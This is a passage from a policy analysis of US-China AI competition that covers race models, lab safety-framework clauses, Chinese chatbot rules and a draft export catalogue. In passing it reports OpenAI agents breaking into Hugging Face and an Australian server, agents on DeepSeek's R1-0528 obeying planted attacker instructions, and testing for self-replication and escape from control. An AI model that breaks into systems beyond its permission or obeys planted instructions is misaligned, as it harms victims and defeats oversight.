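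| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full enemies | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three full enemies | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two at half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether the race is close has no reason to take extreme risks. But real labs know a good deal about their own models, so a government usually has to choose between letting each lab know only its own capabilities (the second column) and making everyone's public (the third). Publishing them doesn't change the risk when the labs are full enemies, but lowers it when their enmity is milder. CAISI's published estimates of how far Chinese labs lag could therefore help, if they convince a nervous American lab that it has time.

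Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more favourable view of information. In their model, unlike in the one-shot race, two firms can speed up or pause at any moment and respond to each other. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so both have more reason to break a tacit slowdown. DeepSeek and OpenAI do respond to each other, which is a point in favour of Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they mostly observe each other's released AI models.

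### A laggard with a chance of winning

Western governments have tried to keep Chinese labs behind, partly through chip controls, and how a lab behaves when it is behind matters for safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1.

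If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the race is safer than if it caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a chance, it cuts corners on safety, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. A measure that leaves Moonshot too far behind to have a real chance of winning could therefore make it more careful, while one that leaves it six months behind and hostile could make it reckless.

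*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence of this from people playing a game. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also took account of what their opponent had done before. The second finding suggests that *a* and *b* are above zero for players in an experiment. It is harder to say whether they are above zero for a lab that answers to investors, engineers and a government.

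Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, only the leader does, and above that neither does. A small safety improvement can therefore tempt a cautious state to deploy, though larger improvements reduce the risk.

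### Whether a greater danger slows the race

Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the expectation that labs and governments will slow down once the danger is large enough. Firms in the model risk disaster whenever capabilities get ahead of safety research. They find that racing is the only equilibrium when that risk is low, both racing and pacing are possible when it is intermediate, and only pacing is possible when it is high.

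Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get a similar result for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider catastrophe bad enough compared with losing the race, pausing is in each one's interest. If they consider it less bad, they may both prefer a mutual pause but race out of distrust, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. If they consider it less bad still, both race.

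*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. A catastrophe would hit both sides equally, so it appears in the payoffs for deploying first and for coming second, and cancels out when a player compares them. A state that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system next month faces the same disaster whether it deploys or not, but going first gives it a chance of control.

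The models differ on what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's model, a race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default, so restraint doesn't make anyone safer. In the other two, a pause can reduce the danger, and the other side may pause as well. Which model fits depends on whether Chinese labs would slow down if American ones did, the response represented by the return arrow in the diagram.

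### When a more careful leader should speed up

If the leading lab is the safer one, a regulator might do harm by slowing it down. Stafford and colleagues include this possibility. A state may deploy a risky technology early to prevent a more reckless rival from deploying it first.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, quantifies the problem for a leading country and a follower six months behind. Many of the inputs come from a worked scenario, including a very high level of danger, so the numbers illustrate how the parts interact and are not forecasts. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29%, but the follower would then overtake it.

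The form of the slowdown also matters, because some rules that make the leader's own development safer raise global risk if the follower keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before the lab uses new models for research both have this effect. They slow the leader most at the end, when its models are most powerful and the follower can catch up. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period avoid some of this added risk.

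The case for speeding up depends on two assumptions. One is that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If both countries' programmes run to completion whatever happens, winning doesn't protect anyone from the loser's mistakes. The other assumption is that the leader can speed up without also speeding up the follower. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances, through copying and published ideas, so a leader that speeds up also gives its rival more to copy. Chinese labs' use of distillation suggests that the second assumption is weak, though nobody knows the real percentage.

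### What changed after DeepSeek R1

On 17 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company's o3-mini model was finished and would ship in a couple of weeks. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Soon afterwards, Donald Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, and Altman welcomed the new competitor and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but this matched the schedule Altman had already announced, so it is weak evidence of race pressure.

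The timing of government decisions also makes it hard to attribute them simply to R1. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to report safety tests to the government, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. But his party had already promised the revocation during the 2024 campaign. In February 2025, after R1's release, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, though his arguments about regulation were older than R1.

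The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds, so that states with burdensome rules might get less. It also called for research on making AI systems more robust and easier to interpret, and for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks. The Commerce Department had given CAISI its present name a month earlier, dropping the word "safety" and making the assessment of foreign models part of its work. In the diagram's terms, the controller's goals had changed.

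There is less evidence about safety effort inside the labs. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, though shorter tests are not necessarily worse in any case. The competitors in that report were mainly American, so even if OpenAI did test less carefully, DeepSeek may have had little to do with it.

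Developers also sometimes delay releases when competition would be expected to prevent it. In July 2025, Altman postponed gpt-oss, OpenAI's answer to the Chinese open models, to allow more safety tests. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release models has also created strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting files, but less plausible for dangers to people who never bought the product.

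In 2026 several lab leaders changed their position. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies stopped. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slower pace, starting with outside evaluators inside each lab, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then an attempt at global coordination. Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. Tan's paper had predicted that warning shots like the break-in would not deter anyone, because the prize for winning stays the same.

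Here too, statements went further than actions. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Two months later Anthropic did change its own schedule. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve the next one, and it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

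Anthropic slowed down four months after Kimi K3 appeared, when Chinese competition had not eased, so a strong rival does not make restraint impossible. But one company's six-week slowdown can't show how much pressure the others feel.

### Clauses that let labs lower their safeguards

Some labs account for race pressure in their own safety rules. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and find that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and it must announce the change. It also promises to "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

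The reasoning is that OpenAI's refusal to help attackers build a weapon prevents less harm if they can already download a model that will help them. But the standard of being more protective than the other developer is easy to meet when that developer has published its weights with hardly any safeguards. Several labs could also each decide that they add little to the risk, even though together they would make it much larger.

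The requirement to announce a change is useful to an analyst because an announcement would be direct evidence that a foreign release had led a domestic lab to lower a safeguard. Such evidence is otherwise very hard to get. The clause alone shows only that the lab has prepared for the possibility.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer and says that whether the company adopts its measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic went further in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. It dropped a commitment to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer said at the time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. None of these clauses mentions China, and an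 American rival could trigger them too.

In a control structure, the clause adds an arrow from the foreign lab to the domestic lab's safety constraint. A regulator can remove that arrow by writing the minimum safeguard into law, because a company can't waive a legal duty by citing a competitor in Hangzhou. The regulator would then have to decide when an outside release has made a safeguard pointless.

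### China as an argument against domestic rules

The argument that regulation helps China is older than DeepSeek. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He was testifying about his company's handling of personal data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

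R1 made the argument more persuasive. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a submission that cited DeepSeek as proof that the US lead was narrowing and asked for relief from state AI laws. The House of Representatives voted in May to block most such laws for ten years, and supporters said a patchwork of state rules would help China win. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025, Trump returned to the idea with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. California and New York still passed their frontier AI laws.

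In Europe, China played a smaller part. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by more than a year. Its main reasons were that technical standards were late and that companies needed relief to compete. European companies compete with American labs at least as much as with Chinese ones. The delay also did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which apply to frontier labs.

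How much a rule helps a foreign rival depends on what the rule delays. Politicians who say that regulation will let China win the AI race seldom specify which kind of rule they mean. Suppose an American lab leads by eight months and a new law requires a month of testing before each release. If the lab keeps developing its next model during that month, every release comes out a month later than it would have, so its lead in released models falls to seven months and stays there. A rule that slows development itself by 10% sets the lab back a month in every ten, and the loss accumulates. Duties to publish a safety framework or report an incident, like those in California, take staff time but hardly delay anything.

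The strength of the lead also matters. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this leads to faster progress as AI does more of the research. On that view, the US could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead. Parrack also considers ways the argument could fail, such as China pooling its computers in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

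### Whether race talk creates the race

Critics argue that describing AI development as a race adds to the danger. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that this language could spread fear, make dialogue harder and start the race it describes. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of China pursuing the decisive, winner-takes-all race to superintelligence that American companies and officials described.

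ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* makes a related complaint about Anthropic's warning that the contest would be decided within about two years. Every month of delay looks dangerous to readers who accept that timeline. The newsletter notes that Amodei had given an earlier date in a previous warning.

Even a proposal to slow AI development can offend the Chinese government. Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown but also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and China's commerce ministry responded by calling the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). American critics attacked the same essay from the opposite position. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump, who was posting about winning that week.

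The reply is that American and Chinese labs compete for customers, and would do so even if politicians never called it a race. Chinese labs publish models that trail the American ones by months, and they take customers from American labs by charging less. The head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

Both sides can be right about different things. Commercial rivalry explains why OpenAI watches DeepSeek's prices, but it doesn't show that losing a few months would be a disaster. Enmity (*e*) in Armstrong and colleagues' model measures the belief that it would be. If managers and officials believe that a Chinese success would be as bad as a catastrophe, *e* is 1 for them, and they will take the risks that go with it even if the belief is false. An analyst should therefore draw two arrows into the regulator's process model,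 one for what foreign labs release and another for what domestic companies and politicians say about them. CAISI can check what the labs release, but some of the claims about them come from companies that are trying to defeat a bill.

### Two policies from the same pressure

Under the formula s = Δ/e, governments can make a leading lab more careful by widening its lead Δ or lowering the enmity *e*. Doubling Δ has the same effect as halving *e*.

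Those who want American labs to have a wider lead often also want lighter domestic rules so that the labs can move faster. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, asked for tighter chip controls to maintain and extend the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes a company policy paper with the same aim. But Anthropic also wants stricter safety rules at home, which shows that one can support a wider lead without supporting lighter domestic rules.

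A longer lead over China may not give a leading American lab more time for tests, because Δ in the formula is the gap between the first team and the second, and the lab's closest rivals are other American labs. If Anthropic is a few weeks ahead of OpenAI, pushing DeepSeek back from eight months to twelve gives Anthropic no more time. Gan's study illustrates how strong the pressure from domestic competition could be. In its model, which contains no foreign lab, three labs racing for a commercial prize rush through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

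A domestic rule that binds all the American labs would relieve that pressure and let them use the national lead for testing. So a policy of widening that lead works best with firmer domestic rules, at least for frontier labs. Deregulation could still make sense for someone who thinks the danger is small and the potential gain is large.

The other policy is to lower enmity through agreements. It would help most where a lead doesn't help, for instance when two countries are almost level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so an agreed slowdown would benefit even the country in front. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise presents restraint as being in the US's own interest rather than a concession. The obvious objection is that China might sign and then cheat, and a one-sided slowdown could leave the more reckless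 lab ahead.

The competitor diagram shows both policies, but it is more useful for analyzing the first. A reader can follow the line from the regulator to OpenAI and ask what the regulator should command. The second policy needs someone who can make a promise on DeepSeek's behalf and enforce it, and the diagram shows no one with authority over DeepSeek.

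## Placing foreign labs under their own government's control

Several bodies in Beijing can order DeepSeek to change its chatbot, refuse it an export licence or stop a foreign company from buying it. To include them, an analyst adds a Chinese branch to the oversight model, with DeepSeek as a controlled process below the Chinese state. The analyst also needs to know which losses these bodies try to prevent, because a regulator with complete control over DeepSeek might censor its answers about Tiananmen Square but never check whether its AI could help someone make a virus.

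### From the party leadership to the published weights

The Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, are at the top of the branch. They control the ministries through plans, laws and appointments. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes the latest five-year plan as a central orienting document for Chinese policy through 2030. Ministries learn from the plan what their superiors want, though it does not order DeepSeek to do anything.

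The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which chatbots companies may offer to the Chinese public. The commerce and science ministries control technology exports. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, reviews foreign investment.

The NDRC has given the clearest recent demonstration of this authority. Rong Zhihui (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, describes the case of Manus, which makes an AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the NDRC told the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus declared itself independent again. Beijing could thus command a company that had left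 the country, though it was concerned about losing the technology, not about the agent's safety.

TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, belongs beside the CAC. It writes test methods and guidance but cannot give labs orders, so its standards matter mainly because the CAC uses them. The lab goes below these bodies, with separate boxes under it for its hosted services and its published weights.

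| Link | Control action | Feedback | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership and State Council to ministries | Plans, laws, appointments | Ministries' reports | Economic development and national security |
| CAC to hosted services | Permission to launch; orders to correct or suspend | The lab's self-assessment; the CAC's own tests; complaints | Political content, then discrimination, privacy and other harms to users |
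| TC260 to the CAC and labs | None of its own; it supplies tests and guidance | Companies' comments on drafts | The same, with voluntary guidance on catastrophic risk |
| Commerce and science ministries to transfers abroad | Registration now; licences and bans if the draft catalogue takes effect | Registration forms | Loss of technology; misuse |
| NDRC to ownership | Blocking or undoing a foreign takeover | Investment reviews | Loss of technology |
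| Lab to hosted services | Filters, updates, closing accounts | Usage logs | What the law requires and the lab chooses |
| Lab to published weights | Safety training and the decision to publish | Tests before release | Mostly the lab's choice |

### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the state. It also covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Companies must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC if their services could influence public opinion, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot.

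The company first tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, a list of blocked keywords and a description of its training data. The office then tests the model with its own questions. If the model passes, the office sends the file to the central CAC, which adds the service to a public list. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this process.

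A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what the tests should cover. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under violations of core socialist values and the rest under discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. The second list includes questions about China's political system, so a model can't pass by refusing every question about politics.

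The 31 risks do not include a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. In an early version of the standard, companies were asked to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but that version included no test for any of these.

The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A lab can therefore train a model, run agents internally and publish the weights without completing the filing process. If a Chinese lab's experimental agent broke into a foreign server during training, as OpenAI's did in Australia, these rules would not have required anyone to check the agent first.

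CAISI's 2025 results suggest that DeepSeek responds to what the CAC tests. Its models repeated far more party narratives than American models did, even when CAISI ran the weights on its own computers, so some of the political training is in the weights. The same weights were also easy to jailbreak with a common method. An American lab might neglect jailbreaks too, but DeepSeek had a regulator checking its political answers and, as far as outsiders can tell, none checking its resistance to attack as carefully.

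### Other binding rules

Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. The labels help people recognize fake videos, but they don't reduce the risk from a model that finds software flaws. Anyone running an open-weight model abroad can also leave the labels out.

China has also begun to enforce rules on chatbots that imitate people. Rong reports that companies must keep minors away from virtual romantic partners and remind adults every two hours that they are not talking to a person. These rules address emotional dependence and self-harm, so China regulates more than political content.

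China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety regulation. The article gives ministries a legal basis for later rules but does not impose any specific testing duty on labs.

China's reporting rules are stricter. Since November 2025, companies that run networks in China have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. But the Chinese deadline applies to incidents on the company's own network, and the report goes to Chinese authorities, so a foreign victim might still not be told.

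Only the science ministry's ethics rules, in force since December 2023, apply before a model exists. They require a second review by outside experts for certain research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger health or safety. The institution's own ethics committee runs the first review, and a local or sectoral authority then organizes the second.

### Guidance and promises on catastrophic risk

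Official Chinese guidance discusses the risks that worry Western analysts. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that TC260 published in September 2025, covers the risks that models will escape human control or spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that open models can pass their faults on to other products and help criminals build malicious models.

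In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behavior before release and be open about their safety measures, but the commitments don't name an inspector or set penalties.

Some Chinese researchers have gone further than the regulators. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines", beyond which a model needs more safeguards, and "red lines", which it must not cross. The laboratory tested recent models for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication, and reported that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line. Researchers in China could therefore supply the missing feedback, but the laboratory has no authority to hold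 back a DeepSeek release.

None of the binding rules described so far requires a lab to test a model for biological misuse or loss of control before publishing it. Part of the reason may be economic. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) quotes Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who says China doesn't want strict legislation, "especially hard law", to weaken companies' incentive to innovate.

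### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one.

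The AI entries cover models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Rong explains the main thresholds. The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict models trained on the less sensitive category of "important data". A large model's core technology would also be restricted if it met any one of these conditions:

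- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the world's top ten.

The first figure, 10²⁶ operations, is the same as California's, but it would cover few models of DeepSeek's usual design, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token (C ≈ 6ND), so a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would reach the threshold only after training on about 450 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as V3 used. The parameter threshold is easier to reach because it counts all of a model's parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed it.

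DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below the size limit, but Rong puts it in the world's top ten. If Z.ai is right about its comparatively small GLM-5.4, size is becoming a poor guide to capability, which is why the ranking condition matters. Officials would still have to choose a ranking, and a model could leave the top ten without becoming less dangerous.

An agent can fall into the restricted category by breaking a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the subtasks, or by coordinating at least 60 agents at once to a specified standard. The draft also covers the design of many AI and memory chips, and technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips.

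Some entries concern misuse. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), its biomedical part would prohibit exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or enhancing their traits by repeatedly growing them under selected conditions. A Western analyst's list of losses includes an engineered virus, but this ban applies to laboratory techniques and not to a chatbot that could help with them.

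### Whether the aim is human control

The commerce ministry said the measures were meant to prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to the translation in PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The ministry mentioned malicious code that could reach non-state groups and threaten critical infrastructure. This concern is probably sincere, because China's own hospitals and power stations are as exposed to such code as those of any other country.

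In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links these talks to Beijing's growing worry about what its labs' models can do in a cyberattack.

But protecting valuable technology is at least as important in the draft as safety. Polysilicon factories have nothing to do with human control of AI, and ranking among the world's top ten does not make a large model uncontrollable. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue stops others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The malicious-code entry is the best evidence of a safety goal, but the thresholds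 for models fit the commercial and strategic goals better.

### What is already in force

The restrictions and bans are still proposals. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described them as proposed on 2 November. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and there is no sign yet of a final catalogue.

Registration, however, has been compulsory since 16 October. Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The requirement also covers exports already under way. The company reports its identity, the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the expected price.

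The announcement does not list safety test results among the main items on the form. Registration can therefore show the ministry that a powerful model is going abroad, but it provides almost no information about the model's hazards, such as what an attacker could do with it.

Labs have started to comply. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Registration took at most six days. As *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration was not the company's first permission to operate internationally.

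### What the draft would mean for open weights

The draft treats the same model very differently depending on how it reaches people abroad.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| A light version running on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
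| New publication of open weights | Licence needed, but automatic |
| Deployment on the lab's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but can be automatic |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |

Suppose Moonshot finishes Kimi K4 after the catalogue takes effect, and the model has 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot could sell access through its API without a licence. To install unpublished weights for a bank in Singapore, it would need a licence, which officials could refuse. It would also need a licence to publish the weights, but an automatic one. According to Xinhua (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said such exports could in effect go ahead as soon as the company reported them. Once the weights were public, they would fall outside the controls, and the Singaporean bank could download them.

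A Western analyst concerned with misuse would consider this backwards, because Moonshot could hold a known customer like the bank to a contract, while a public release also reaches criminals and can't be undone. The arrangement makes more sense as support for an open-source strategy that has served China well. An industry ministry official said in July that people had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

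Stricter rules seemed possible in July, when RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that the restrictions under discussion could apply to open-weight models as well as closed ones. Two lawyers involved in the consultations before publication told Yuyuan Tantian that some AI entries kept changing over several months and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Lobbying may therefore have softened the treatment of open weights, though the government also had its own reasons to protect them.

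The ban on malicious-code technology could still stop a release. Kimi K4 would pass if officials apply the ban only to specialized hacking tools, but if they apply it to any model that can write working malware, they could forbid Moonshot to publish the weights, because automatic licences do not cover prohibited technology. How officials interpret the ban will probably matter more for Western security than the 2-trillion-parameter limit.

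Even an automatic licence would change the control structure. At present a lab can publish weights whenever it chooses, without approval. A licence would give the ministries a regular point of contact with the lab before publication. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001 and could later replace the automatic licence with a real review, for example after a serious attack using a Chinese model. This link belongs in the model as an existing channel that does not yet restrict releases.

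### What DeepSeek discloses

If the home state publishes little about a lab's safety, the lab's own disclosures matter more. DeepSeek's best-known disclosure came in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 with a safety assessment in the supplementary material. The company had released the model eight months earlier, and added safety details to the paper after the journal's reviewers commented.

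DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about the same as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It rated the hosted service more highly because a separate filter checks conversations against a list of risky keywords and passes suspicious ones to another model for a decision. Someone who downloads R1 does not get the filter, and DeepSeek advises developers to add a similar one. It also admits that people can remove an open model's protections by training it further.

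These disclosures are candid, but they mainly cover harmful answers to questions. A company reading them would not have learned that agents running on R1-0528 follow instructions planted by an attacker, which CAISI reported the same month.

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had not published a frontier risk framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that the company had privately tested its models for risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks. If the report is correct, DeepSeek has information that foreign governments would want, but nobody outside the company can check how rigorous the tests were or whether a bad result would have delayed a release.

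In Seoul in 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework. Outsiders can learn little about any particular model from Zhipu's signature, and by SemiAnalysis's count, Chinese labs seldom publish test results.

An outsider can check some things. Anyone with enough computing power can test the published weights, and anyone can see whether the hosted app labels its output. *China’s AI Landscape* uses the CAC's public registry to track who is building which services and where. But the registry shows only that a service completed its filing. It doesn't include the model's score on the CAC's tests, the questions the provincial office asked or any orders the CAC gave the lab in private.

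### Drawing too much control or too little

The Chinese branch should therefore include the Chinese government, because it is the only government that could stop DeepSeek from publishing a dangerous model. But its rules are mostly about politics, so placing the CAC above DeepSeek doesn't mean that someone in China is guarding against every serious misuse of DeepSeek's models.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a release would cause 100 units of harm and there is a one-in-five chance that Beijing would prevent it. The expected harm is 80. An analyst who leaves Beijing out of the model prepares for 100, which is 25% too much, while one who relies on Beijing prepares for none. For a hospital or a national cyber agency, leaving out a weak controller is clearly the smaller mistake.

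Defences at home work poorly against an engineered virus, so even a small chance that Beijing would hold back an AI model is worth trying to increase. Foreign ministry officials can't do that if their model of AI oversight leaves out the Chinese ministries. They could also miss a sudden change in Beijing's policy. If China's commerce ministry stopped automatically approving open releases, American companies that depend on new versions of Qwen would need another supplier.

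One way to avoid both mistakes is to draw a separate arrow for each safety constraint and label it with the evidence that the controller enforces that constraint. For political content on DeepSeek's hosted service, the CAC meets all four conditions for control: it has a goal, legal power, its own tests and a reasonably good understanding of the model. For biological misuse of open weights, the state can stop publication and recognizes the danger in its guidance, but no public rule requires the relevant tests, so that arrow should be dashed.

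Officials can also use a dashed arrow to work out what to ask for. China's commerce ministry already requires DeepSeek to submit a form before licensing a listed technology abroad, and it could add a question about tests for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. China could do this without giving up its open-source policy. Western officials would still need some way to learn the answers, since the form goes to the ministry.

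## Linking national governments in a global model

A full diagram of AI oversight has at least two branches, with American labs below the US government and DeepSeek below the Chinese government. An analyst can connect the branches by drawing an international body above both governments, with authority to command them, so that an order could pass from that body through the Chinese government to DeepSeek. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the governments level and join them with sideways arrows. Each government then controls its own labs but takes account of what the other does, and the US government can send the Chinese government warnings, offers or requests, but not orders.

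### A superior or an equal

Aviation uses both arrangements. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives the example of collision avoidance. When two airliners get too close, a device in each one instructs its crew to climb or descend, and the devices exchange messages so that the crews aren't sent in the same direction. Neither device is in charge of the other, but air traffic controllers on the ground supervise both crews.

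In July 2002 the two arrangements conflicted over Überlingen in southern Germany. The devices had coordinated correctly, telling a Russian airliner to climb and a cargo plane to descend. But the air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both planes descended and collided, killing 71 people. The rules available to the crew did not make clear enough which instruction took priority.

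A similar conflict could arise if an analyst adds an international body to a diagram in which Washington and Beijing also deal with each other directly. After a serious incident, Washington might ask Beijing to shut down a lab's servers while the international body tells Beijing to keep them running for investigators. Someone has to decide in advance which takes priority.

Subordinates may also distort information that a superior needs. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* describes a study of companies in which division managers may exaggerate how special their situation is to influence headquarters. The study found that leaving decisions to the divisions can be better even when coordination is critical. This result may not carry over to the United States and China, which do not share an owner as managers of one company do. But a government could easily exaggerate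 the danger of a rival's lab to sway an international body.

### What equal controllers need

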